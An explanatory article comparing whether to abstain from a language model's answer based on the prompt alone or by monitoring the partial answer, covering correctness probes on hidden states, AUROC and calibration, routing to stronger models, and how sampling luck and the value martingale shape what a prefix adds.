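# Abstaining before or during generation: what a partial answer adds to a prediction from the prompt

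## The choice between deciding at the prompt and watching the answer unfold

Abstention means withholding a language model's answer and either refusing or passing the question to a person or a stronger model. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the subject, gives three reasons to abstain: the question may have no good answer, the answer may do harm, or the model may be unable to get it right. A designer can often judge the first two from the prompt alone. It is harder to predict whether a model will make a mistake in the middle of a long calculation, and this may become clear only while the model is writing.

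Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, observe that most methods decide whether to abstain either before the model has written anything or after it has finished. Their own method re-estimates the chance of success at every step and stops when that chance falls too low. The case for doing this depends on how much a partial answer adds to a prediction from the prompt. Nearly all the measurements come from small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), because the methods need access to a model's internals. Most of the tests are in mathematics, and a smaller body of work covers software agents.

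### How an answer takes shape

Language models process text as tokens, which are short pieces of text such as words, parts of words, digits or symbols. Given the prompt and any text written so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The system picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it picks a special token that marks the end. At any point before then, the tokens already written form a partial generation, or prefix.

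Many models now write out intermediate steps before answering, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. In small models, at least, the answer usually does not exist until the model has written those steps. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports an experiment that stopped two Qwen models, of 3 and 7 billion parameters, after each step of a grade-school word problem and made them answer immediately. After one step, they solved fewer than 5 percent as many problems as they did with the whole chain. An attempt can therefore still succeed or fail for a long stretch of the chain.

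How an answer unfolds can depend partly on chance. Under greedy decoding, the system always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same response each time. Under sampling, which is common in practice and tends to help on reasoning tasks, it draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Two attempts at the same question can then diverge after one early draw. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because the birthday is in autumn.

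Models can get even easy questions wrong on some attempts. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures how often models get easy questions right every time, and the best score was 92.4 percent, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026). A model can therefore be given a success rate on each question. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) estimates this rate by running the model on the same question many times (fifty for smaller models, five for a larger one) and counting the right answers. Thirty right answers in fifty attempts give a success rate of 0.6.

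### A sum that goes wrong halfway

In the slides for their paper, Davidov and colleagues use the question "What is half of 24?" One attempt runs "To halve 24: 24 × 2 = 48." This is correct up to the second "24". In their example, the model then gives the division sign a probability of 0.82 and the multiplication sign 0.18. The next token strongly affects the chance that the final answer will be correct, which is 0.95 after a division sign and 0.27 after a multiplication sign. Even after a multiplication sign, the model can still correct its error.

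That chance is the value of the prefix. In symbols, with x for the prompt and y₁…yₜ for the tokens so far:

V(x, y₁…yₜ) = P(final answer correct | x, y₁…yₜ)

Just before the model samples the token that separates the two branches, the value is the average of the branches' values, weighted by their probabilities: 0.82 × 0.95 + 0.18 × 0.27 ≈ 0.83. After the token is sampled, the value is either 0.95 or 0.27. The value is always a forecast about the *final* answer, so a prefix can contain a wrong intermediate result and still have a high value if the model usually recovers from that kind of mistake.

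Longer attempts seem to fail in a similar way. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split a small model's solutions to competition problems into segments. They had a much stronger model mark where the reasoning first became invalid, with people checking its work. More than 85 percent of the failures began in the first 30 percent of the text, and the text after the mistake was mostly coherent and followed from it. When the researchers restarted the model several times from the last valid segment, more than a fifth of the failed attempts reached a correct answer at least once, so the model was capable of solving those problems.

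The 85 percent figure partly reflects how Zhu and colleagues measured an error's position. They measured it as a share of the attempt's total length, and failed attempts ran on long after the error, which makes the error look earlier. The model was also very small by current standards, at 1.5 billion parameters. Still, a monitor could save computation when an error comes early and pages of useless text follow.

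### Reading the model's internals

A monitor can estimate the value from the text itself or from the token probabilities, but much of the research uses hidden states. A model computes its next-token probabilities by passing the text through a stack of layers, and a hidden state is the vector of numbers that a layer holds for a token. It depends only on the prompt and the tokens up to that point, so a monitor that reads it during generation has no access to the rest of the answer.

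A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden state and, in this case, predicts the probability that the final answer will be correct. To build one, researchers record hidden states while the model answers many questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and fit the classifier to the results. A linear probe is little more than a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. Davidov and colleagues use a slightly more complex probe, a two-layer network with about ten thousand parameters, on models with roughly 4 and 7 billion parameters. Running it at every token takes almost no computation, so the added computation of watching an answer unfold comes from generating the tokens that the probe reads.

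### Before, during and after

A prompt-only decision is a single choice to answer or abstain, made before the first token. If the system abstains, it uses no computation on generation. The decision can draw only on the question and the model's hidden states after processing it. For "What is half of 24?", a good predictor would rate the question as easy and let the attempt proceed. It could not detect that this attempt will contain a multiplication sign, because that token has not yet been sampled.

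A system that waits until the end can inspect the whole response. It can compare the answer, 48, with the question, run a checking program, or ask the same question again and see whether the answers agree. But by then it has generated every token. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found, across ten reasoning models, that shorter attempts at the same question were more often correct, so a system that abstains only at the end often uses more computation on the answers it discards than on those it keeps.

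Abstention during generation lies between the two. The simplest version estimates the value once, at a fixed position such as the hundredth token. Dynamic monitoring re-estimates it throughout and can stop at any point. In the running example, the estimate drops from 0.83 to 0.27 at the multiplication sign, and the system can stop there, before the model writes "48". Stopping there will sometimes be a mistake, since on the slides' figures about one in four such attempts would have ended with the correct answer.

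If a response would run to 1,000 tokens and end in failure, refusing from the prompt alone generates no tokens, stopping at token 300 generates 300, and refusing at the end generates all 1,000. If a probe could have predicted the failure from the prompt, the 300 tokens generated before the monitor stopped the response were unnecessary. To justify those extra tokens, the monitor has to do better on other questions, by catching failures that the prompt did not reveal or by allowing attempts that a prompt-only rule would have blocked.

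The literature calls these three moments input-processing, in-processing and output-processing. Wen and colleagues use "input-processing" mainly for checks on whether a question is answerable or safe, while Davidov and colleagues use it for predicting from the prompt whether the model will succeed.

In all of these cases, the system stops an attempt that looks likely to fail, and the user gets the fallback. Other systems stop because the model already has its answer and further reasoning is redundant. *Stop When Enough* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents REFRAIN, which stops once a provisional answer has appeared and new steps repeat old ones. It used 20 to 55 percent fewer tokens at roughly the same accuracy or better. *ESTAR* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that stops when the answer has settled. It cut average reasoning from 4,799 tokens to 1,290, while accuracy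 fell from 74.9 to 74.2 percent.

### Keeping score

Suppose a model would get 65 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. With abstention switched on, it answers 80 and gets 60 right. Its abstention rate, the share of questions it leaves unanswered, is 20 percent. Its selective accuracy, the share of its answers that are correct, is 60 out of 80, or 75 percent. Neither figure means much without the other, since a model can reach a high selective accuracy by answering only the question it is most confident about.

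The strongest current models already abstain a good deal on their own. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall that penalises wrong answers but not refusals, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79 percent of questions right and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its scale suggests, the model got about 12 percent wrong and left about 9 percent unanswered or only partly answered, for a selective accuracy near 87 percent.

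Whether the 20 abstentions in the first example improved the score depends on the fallback value, which is the reward for abstaining when a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The model would have got 5 of those 20 questions right, a rate of 0.25, so abstaining helps only if the fallback value is higher than that. With a fallback value of 0.3, the system earns 60 points from its answers and 6 from its abstentions, a total of 66, against 65 for answering everything. With a fallback value of 0.2, it earns 64 and would have done better to answer everything. Davidov and colleagues turn the same comparison into a formal rule for when to stop within a single attempt.

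Kalai and colleagues reach the same quantity through exam marking. They propose telling a model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90 percent confident, and then giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and minus 9 for a mistake. Adding 9 to every mark and dividing by 10 turns these scores into 1, 0.9 and 0, so the fallback value equals the confidence threshold. Under ordinary marking, "I don't know" and a mistake both score 0, so the fallback value is zero and a guess never scores worse than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining.

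A predictor's AUROC is the probability that it gives a random success a higher score than a random failure; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two successful attempts score 0.9 and 0.6, and two failed ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the success has the higher score in three of the four success-failure pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. The source of the pairs matters a great deal, because a predictor that only tells easy questions from hard ones can have a high AUROC when the successes and failures come from different questions.

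A predictor is calibrated if its estimates match how often the predicted outcome occurs. Kalai and colleagues use the standard example of a weather forecaster. On days with a 70 percent forecast of rain, it should rain about 70 percent of the time. Of 100 attempts to which a calibrated probe gives a value of 0.7, about 70 should end correctly. A predictor can rank attempts perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Halving every estimate leaves the AUROC unchanged but lowers the healthy prefix's estimate from 0.83 to 0.415, so a system with a fallback value of 0.5 would stop it. Calibration therefore matters to an operator who sets the threshold directly from the value of the fallback, but not to one who only wants to drop the least promising fifth of attempts, which depends only on their order.

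The choice between deciding at the prompt and watching the answer unfold depends on whether the partial answer contains information about the final answer that a good predictor could not have drawn from the prompt, and whether that information is worth the tokens needed to get it. Even new information may not be worth those tokens. A warning at token 950 of 1,000 saves only fifty tokens. A fall in value from 0.83 to 0.6, however accurately the probe measures it, does not change the decision when the fallback is worth 0.3, because continuing is still better.

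## How well success can be predicted from the prompt alone

Deciding from the prompt alone takes almost no extra compute, because the model has to process the prompt anyway. The better these decisions are, the less a partial answer can add. On mathematics and coding questions, probes that predict success from only the prompt's hidden states mostly reach AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.9. Part of that performance comes from features of the question that a much simpler program could detect in its text.

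### Training a model to predict its own success

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters to estimate P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer ("I know"). They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question to estimate the model's success rate, then added an output to the model and trained it to predict that rate from the question alone. On new trivia questions, the largest model's estimates were well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864.

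The ability to predict success carried over only partly to other tasks. Training on trivia alone gave an AUROC of 0.624 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems for which the model wrote out its reasoning. Adding arithmetic, story completion and programming to the training, but still no GSM8K problems, raised the AUROC to 0.752. Calibration was often poor on unfamiliar tasks, where the trivia-trained models mostly underestimated their chance of success.

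A model could score well on this test by learning which questions are hard for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues took two 12-billion-parameter models with different training data and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them got right. Each model gave an average P(IK) of 0.46 to 0.48 to the questions only it could answer, and about 0.41 to those only the other could. The estimates therefore contained some information about the particular model, but the difference was only about six percentage points.

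*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* also includes an experiment that comes close to monitoring. The model received the opening part of a worked solution to a GSM8K problem as a hint, and P(IK), its estimated probability of answering correctly, generally rose as more of the solution was revealed. Hints that led to a wrong answer also raised P(IK), but by less. The estimator responded to partial work in roughly the right way, even though it had been trained only on questions without hints.

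### Probes on the last prompt tokens

More recent studies leave the model unchanged and train a small probe on its hidden states. Lugoloobi and colleagues did this for several Qwen models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, which has low, medium and high reasoning settings. The questions came from GSM8K, three sets of competition mathematics (MATH, AMC and AIME) and the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. They predicted the success rate over repeated samples as well as yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether the greedy answer or the most common of five sampled answers is right.

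Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's question to mark where the model's reply begins. The hidden states at these tokens draw on the whole question, so they are a natural place to look for signs of whether the model will succeed. The researchers trained a linear probe for every combination of layer and token position, chose the best one on validation questions, and tested it once on new questions. They compared it with two baselines that don't use the model's internals. One counts the words in the question. The other uses TF-IDF, which records which words appear and gives more weight to rare ones, so this baseline can learn which topics tend to go with failure.

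For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B under greedy decoding, the linear probe had an average AUROC of 0.84 across MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2025, against 0.64 for TF-IDF and 0.61 for length. The AIME result is almost useless here because the model solved two of the 30 problems. On the 5,000 MATH test problems, the probe scored 0.84, TF-IDF 0.76 and length 0.70. The hidden states add information, but the question's words alone provide about three quarters of the probe's gain over chance.

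Lugoloobi and colleagues compared how difficult AMC problems are for people and for the model, using the problems' difficulty ratings, which are based on students' results. Probes predicted these human ratings with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but the model's success rate with only 0.40 to 0.64, where 1 means two orderings match and 0 means they are unrelated. Even so, a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B's own results predicted that model's failures better than the human ratings did.

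The evidence for code is similar. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model 444 LiveCodeBench tasks, and it solved 40 percent on the first attempt. A linear probe on the last prompt token predicted which tasks the model would solve, with a mean AUROC of 0.881 over 50 random train-test splits.

Longer prompts tend to describe harder tasks, and prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657. To remove the effect of length, Di Cicco fitted a separate straight line to predict each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state from the prompt's length in tokens, subtracted the predictions, and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe still reached an AUROC of 0.842, so length explains little of the result.

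The tasks ranged from easy to hard, and their wording, not just their length, may reveal how hard each one is. On LiveCodeBench, Lugoloobi and colleagues found that TF-IDF reached 0.83 to 0.86 for three small models, compared with 0.81 to 0.91 for the linear probe. They predicted whether any of five programs would pass, so their figures are not directly comparable with Di Cicco's, but the results suggest that the words of a task could account for much of his 0.842.

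### What happens when the questions change

A probe may learn shortcuts that work only for the kind of question it was trained on. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Answer Needed*, using a very simple probe on six open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They averaged the hidden states separately for questions the model got right and questions it got wrong, then scored each new question by where its hidden state fell along the line between the two averages.

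After training on trivia, this probe had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.83 on new trivia questions. It also worked on questions about which country a city is in (0.73 to 0.88) and on simple sums (0.78 to 0.86). On GSM8K it scored between 0.50 and 0.60, little better than chance. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models may represent success at recalling facts and success at mathematical reasoning differently. A probe trained on GSM8K itself classified about two thirds of cases correctly, compared with half for the trivia-trained probe, so the hidden states contained some usable information.

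Their GSM8K test was unusual, though, because the prompt asked for the final number straight away, with no written reasoning, and the models got only 11 to 44 percent of the problems right. The result is therefore weak evidence about models that reason before they answer. Probes can transfer reasonably well within mathematics when the model writes out its steps. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Lugoloobi and colleagues found that a probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.79 on MATH, against 0.85 for one trained on MATH. For GPT-OSS-20B at its high setting, the gap was much larger, at 0.66 against 0.86.

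Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained a predictor without access to the answering model, using only a numerical summary of the question's text from a separate OpenAI model. This predictor beat the hidden-state probe on trivia for five of the six models, but its performance fell to about chance or below on simple sums. Hidden states may therefore offer no advantage over a good summary of the text on familiar questions, though they were more useful when the questions changed.

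In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had small models write the conclusions of logical arguments. They tried to predict success before the answer began, and tested how well the predictors transferred. A baseline with four simple measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and prompt length, beat every hidden-state probe. So a high AUROC alone does not show that a probe has found anything specific to the model.

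### Asking the model whether it can answer

Asking the model directly for its confidence is simpler and doesn't require access to its hidden states, but it tends to work badly in small open-weight models. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues asked their six models for a percentage confidence before answering each question. On trivia, the stated percentages had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.64, well below the probe's. A model that gives the same percentage for every question gets 0.50.

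An experiment by Villuri and colleagues shows that a model's hidden states can contain useful information that is missing from its reply. They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises, and half of them did. The model answered YES every time, so it was right half the time, but a linear probe on its hidden states distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96.

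The model's token probabilities still contained most of that information. YES was always more probable than NO, but the margin was usually wider when the conclusion was valid, and the margin alone distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89. The model always picks the more probable word, so it answered YES every time. When the researchers required a larger margin before counting an answer as YES, accuracy rose from 50 to 81 percent. Showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect.

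The task was to check logic rather than predict success, but "can you answer this?" is also a yes-or-no question, so a model that leans heavily towards yes would fail at it in the same way. A probe also has the advantage of being trained on many examples of the same model's right and wrong answers, which a model that is only asked the question doesn't have.

Probes have less of an advantage with larger models. In the logic task, a 4-billion-parameter model answered 93 percent of the questions correctly, and the probe's lead over the token probabilities shrank to 0.01. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter model, the largest they tested, to predict its own success on simple sums, it scored 0.91, while their trivia-trained probe scored 0.84.

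Overconfidence persists in much stronger models. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models, up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to estimate their chance of success on 1,140 Python tasks. They switched off hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve a task before estimating its chance of success. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most ranked the tasks better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better, except in the Claude family.

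Barkan and colleagues then tested the models' decisions by offering each model a series of contracts that paid $1 for a success, cost $1 for a failure and paid nothing if the model declined. That gives declining a fallback value of 0.5. They chose the tasks so that each model could do half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. The models' choices were roughly sensible given their own estimates, but those estimates were too high, so the models earned less than they could have. GPT-4.1, for example, roughly broke even. After seeing some of their attempts fail, the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 accepted fewer contracts and earned considerably more, although they had become only slightly better at telling which tasks they could do.

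The wording of the self-assessment prompt also matters. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) let models abstain on hard questions after reflecting on them. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 28.2 percent right when it had to answer everything. Its selective accuracy was 35.2 percent when it first considered its confidence, and 41.5 percent when it also considered its ability and the effort required. Gemini 3.0 Flash barely improved, from 52.4 to 53.2 percent. Its ratings became more informative, but it used them poorly when deciding whether to abstain. A system that applied its own threshold to those ratings might do better. However, written reflection uses tokens, so the decision is no longer strictly made before the first token.

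### Sending hard questions to a stronger model

A probe that predicts success from the prompt alone can be used to choose which questions to send to a stronger model. Lugoloobi and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer a MATH problem only if its predicted chance of success was at least 0.6, and sent the rest to GPT-OSS-20B at medium reasoning effort. This routing matched GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy of 91.2 percent and cut the cost by 17 percent.

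They also built a router that chooses among five options: two 7-billion-parameter models and GPT-OSS-20B at each of its three reasoning settings. Each option has its own probe, which predicts the chance of success. The router subtracts a penalty for expected cost from that prediction and picks the option with the highest result. On MATH it reached 92.1 percent accuracy for $12.56, about 70 percent less than the $40.00 it cost GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning to reach 92.0 percent.

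The comparison overstates the router's benefit because the high setting is poor value on these problems. Running GPT-OSS-20B at medium on everything gives 91.4 percent for $11.78, so the router gained less than a percentage point for slightly more money. A router with perfect predictions of which models would succeed could reach 95.7 percent for about $6.40. Better predictions would therefore be very valuable, whether they came from the prompt or from the first part of an answer.

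### What longer reasoning does to the forecast

The probes' average AUROC for GPT-OSS-20B fell as the model reasoned for longer, from 0.78 at the low setting to 0.70 at medium and 0.64 at high. Over the same range its accuracy on MATH rose from 86.6 to 92.0 percent. A nonlinear probe, a small two-layer network, still averaged 0.76 at the high setting. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning makes success harder to read from the prompt's hidden states, at least for a linear probe. The results for the separate test sets are less tidy:

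| Test set | Problems | Accuracy, low → high | Linear probe AUROC, low → high | Nonlinear probe AUROC, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 86.6% → 92.0% | 0.85 → 0.86 | 0.82 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 90.0% → 94.4% | 0.77 → 0.68 | 0.61 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 40.0% → 93.3% | 0.73 → 0.38 | 0.86 |
| AMC (not in the average) | 2,975 | 60.3% → 83.7% | 0.79 → 0.69 | 0.69 |

Much of the fall comes from AIME, where the model at its high setting solved 28 of the 30 problems, so the AUROC of 0.38 depends on how the probe ranked two failures. Without AIME, the average falls only from 0.81 to 0.77. The nonlinear probe recovers only by ranking the same two failures better, since it did no better than the linear probe on the other test sets.

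Some evidence still suggests a real decline. On AMC, which has nearly 3,000 test problems, the AUROC fell by 0.10. On MATH, the probe scored 0.84 for the ordinary chat version of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.74 for the version trained to reason at length. But the probe for GPT-OSS-20B did not get worse on MATH, so the decline is not universal.

One explanation is that the prompt's hidden states determine less of the outcome when the model does more computation after reading the prompt. These states come from a single pass through the model's layers. That pass includes most of the relevant computation if the model answers immediately, but if it writes thousands of tokens first, most of the computation is still to come, including the steps where it may make or correct a mistake. The prompt can still show that a problem is of a difficult kind, but it may be less useful for predicting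 whether the model will solve it.

The decline could also have a simpler cause. A model that reasons for longer solves more problems, and its remaining failures may be isolated mistakes with little in common. TF-IDF, which uses only the words of the question, also got worse on AMC, falling from 0.69 to 0.63, so at least part of the decline probably comes from a change in which problems the model fails. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not probe during generation, so their results cannot show whether the information missing from the prompt appears later in the answer.

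## Where new information in a partial answer could come from

Suppose a model has to multiply 4,738 by 6,259, and that it often makes mistakes when a problem needs a long run of carries. The prompt's hidden state already shows that this is a multiplication of two four-digit numbers, and therefore fairly hard, so a probe that finds the same fact in a later hidden state adds nothing to a prediction from the prompt. The question also determines whether the problem needs a long run of carries, but this becomes easy to see only after the model has worked out the partial products. If the system samples its tokens, the model may also happen to write a 7 where it would usually write an 8, which nobody could predict from the prompt.

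We can call these three sources of information visible difficulty, buried difficulty and sampling luck. When a probe on the prefix beats a probe on the prompt because of buried difficulty, a better prompt-only probe might achieve the same gain without generating anything, but if the gain comes from sampling luck, only a probe that sees part of the answer can achieve it.

### What a prefix adds under greedy decoding

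Greedy decoding removes the randomness of sampling, so the prompt determines the whole response, and the chance that the final answer is right is exactly 0 or 1. An observer with unlimited computation could work out which from the prompt alone and would learn nothing from the first 300 tokens. But the obvious way to do this is to run the model to the end, and a prompt-only decision avoids that computation.

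Standard information theory ignores that cost. Its data processing inequality implies that a prefix computed from the prompt cannot contain more information about the outcome than the prompt does. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that takes the observer's limits into account. Let F be the set of predictors that the observer is able to use, and let H_F(Y | X) be the lowest average log loss (a penalty for giving low probability to what actually happens) that any of them achieves when predicting Y from X. The usable information in X is the improvement over predicting without X:

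I_F(X → Y) = H_F(Y | nothing) − H_F(Y | X)

Computation can increase this quantity. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which in principle contains all the information in the decrypted text but is useless to a reader who cannot break the code.

For example, suppose a question has two independent yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be yes or no, and the model succeeds exactly when they match. A linear probe on the prompt reads the features separately, so it can do no better than predict a 0.5 chance of success every time, and its usable information is zero. If the model then computes whether the features match and stores the result in its hidden state, the same kind of probe predicts the outcome perfectly and gains one bit of usable information. But a two-layer probe could have combined the features at the prompt, and for that probe the prefix would add nothing.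 So under greedy decoding, the measured gain from a prefix depends on how good the prompt-only probe is.

Real models do far more computation than this between the prompt and the answer, and a small probe cannot reproduce it. Davidov and colleagues remark that even with deterministic decoding, the prompt often gives little indication of which line of reasoning the model will follow or where it might fail.

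Evidence on when a model's answer can be read from its hidden states fits this picture, at least in large models. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes to read the eventual answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from their hidden states. On easy recall questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the probes could identify the final answer far earlier than a monitor that read only the written reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the models seemed to need much more of their reasoning. Stopping generation when the probe's confidence was high cut the number of tokens by up to 80 percent on MMLU but only up to 30 percent on GPQA-Diamond, at similar accuracy. But the probes predicted which answer the model would give, and a model can settle early on a wrong one.

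The early signal did not appear in a smaller model. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) used a similar procedure with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and questions with four options. Just before the model first mentioned an option that it would not finally choose, the probe identified that option 79 percent of the time and the final answer only 30 percent of the time. The probe seemed to be detecting the option the model was about to mention rather than its final answer. However, one of the experiment's controls failed, and the probe read only 64 tokens at a time instead of the whole prefix, so the result doesn't refute Boppana and colleagues.

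In practice, greedy decoding does not always give the same output for the same prompt either. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions can change the last digits of a sum. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size affects that order. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this tiny difference can change which one is chosen. In a test for *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one prompt gave the same greedy output alone and in three larger batches, but in a batch of eight the output differed from token 58 onwards. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that higher-precision arithmetic almost eliminated such differences. To an observer who sees only the prompt, these differences act like a small amount of random sampling.

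### How much of the outcome is left to chance

With sampling, each question has a success rate p somewhere between 0 and 1. Let Y be 1 when an attempt succeeds and 0 when it fails. Over attempts at many questions, the variance of Y splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]

Var(p) measures how much success rates differ between questions. It includes both visible and buried difficulty, since both are properties of the question. E[p(1 − p)] is the average variance between attempts at the same question, which comes from randomness in sampling. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses the same split, known as the law of total variance, to work out how precise benchmark scores are.

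For abstention, E[p(1 − p)] is the room left for information about the particular attempt. Somebody who knew every question's exact success rate would still have a mean squared error of E[p(1 − p)], and could reduce it only by looking at the attempt. Two sets of questions with the same overall accuracy can differ greatly in this respect:

| Questions | Overall accuracy | Var(p) | E[p(1 − p)] | Share of variance within questions |
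|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half with p = 0.05, half with p = 0.95 | 50% | 0.2025 | 0.0475 | 19% |
| All with p = 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 100% |

In the mixed set, every success rate is 0.45 away from the mean, and 0.45² is 0.2025. The variance within each question is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. A predictor that knew only the success rates would have an AUROC of 0.95 on this set and 0.5 on the other, where the questions are all equally hard. (AUROC can be split in a similar way, into pairs of attempts at the same question and pairs at different questions.)

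Real benchmarks seem to lie between these extremes. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that the success rates of a benchmark's questions fit a Beta(m, 1 − m) distribution, where m is the overall accuracy. This distribution is U-shaped, with many questions near 0 or 1, and it implies that exactly half of the outcome variance lies within questions. That share is probably too high for a single model, because Wang pooled answers from several models with similar accuracy, so any disagreement between them counts as variance within a question. Better models also had more questions near 0 or 1, which leaves less variance for attempt-specific information to explain.

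The split also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how often the system picks less probable tokens. Wang compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of understanding code. At a temperature of 0.8, most of the noise in the comparison came from variation between attempts at the same question, and at 0.2 most came from variation between questions. The total noise stayed about the same. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the outcome depend more on the question, so a monitor can learn less from a partial answer.

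Longer reasoning may have the opposite effect. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, usually at least 30 times per question, and measured what share of their error came from inconsistency rather than a consistent mistake. That share rose with reasoning length on both science questions and software tasks. Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, but the pattern also held between longer and shorter attempts at the same question.

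However, inconsistent errors do not always give a monitor successes to distinguish from failures. A model that gives a different wrong answer every time is highly inconsistent, but every attempt fails. On the multiple-choice tests, Hägele and colleagues also changed the worked examples in the prompt from one run to the next, so some of the inconsistency came from the prompt rather than from sampling. Their results make it plausible that sampling luck matters more in long tasks, but do not show how much more.

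### Why watching spreads the forecasts without shifting their average

Sampling luck enters one token at a time. The weighted average that gave 0.83 in the example of halving 24 applies before every token:

V(x, y₁…yₜ) = Σ π(w) × V(x, y₁…yₜ, w)

The sum runs over every possible next token w, and π(w) is the probability of w. The value is a martingale, meaning that its expected level after the next token always equals its present level, because it already takes every possible continuation into account.

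In that example, the arithmetic sign moves the value to either 0.95 or 0.27. The average forecast stays the same, but each forecast is more informative. The variance of the outcome is 0.83 × 0.17, or about 0.14, before the sign and averages about 0.07 after it, so this one token removes roughly half of the uncertainty.

Over a complete response, the value moves from the question's success rate p to either 0 or 1. The squared steps sum, on average, to p(1 − p), the same quantity as in the variance split. The largest steps can come early or late, and a monitor is most useful when they come early.

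The martingale property also limits how often a monitor can justifiably stop attempts at an easy question. Take a question with a success rate of 0.95 and a monitor that knows the true probability of success throughout each attempt and stops the attempt if it falls to 0.3 or lower. At least 70 percent of the attempts it stops would have failed. Only 5 percent of all attempts would fail without the monitor, so it can stop at most about 7 percent of attempts (0.05 ÷ 0.7). For a question with a success rate of 0.5, the limit is about 71 percent.

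A probe's estimate can also change when the true value does not. Suppose a question looks easy but contains a trap, so that the model succeeds only 10 percent of the time. A probe's estimate may start at 0.7 and fall to 0.1 as the trap becomes apparent, even though the true value was about 0.1 from the start. On a graph, this would look just like an attempt going wrong. Other attempts at the same question would distinguish the two cases, because the estimate would usually fall in those attempts too if the probe had initially missed the trap.

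A calibrated probe's average estimate over all attempts equals the overall success rate at every point in the response. If the average drifts while the set of attempts stays the same, the probe is poorly calibrated. Shorter attempts tend to succeed more often, so those still running at token 1,000 probably succeed less often than average. A falling average estimate among them therefore doesn't indicate poor calibration.

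### Measuring the changes by resampling

Researchers can estimate the value without a probe by cutting a response off, generating many continuations and counting how they end. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, did this at every token of GPT-3.5's greedy responses to about 30 questions from each of seven tasks. At each position, they tried every next token with a probability of at least 5 percent, up to ten, and sampled 30 continuations from each. This took about a million tokens per response, so the method is useful for studying models but impractical for monitoring them.

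Some responses changed direction at a single token. In one, the model had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. Continuations from the first 33 tokens most often ended with the correct answer, Robin Tunney. At token 34 the model began to write the name of Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967, and from then on nearly all continuations ended with that wrong answer. In a physics question, the model set up an equation that gives the right answer, 8.9, but wrote 9.8. The first digit had a 54 percent chance of being 9 and a 29 percent chance of being 8.

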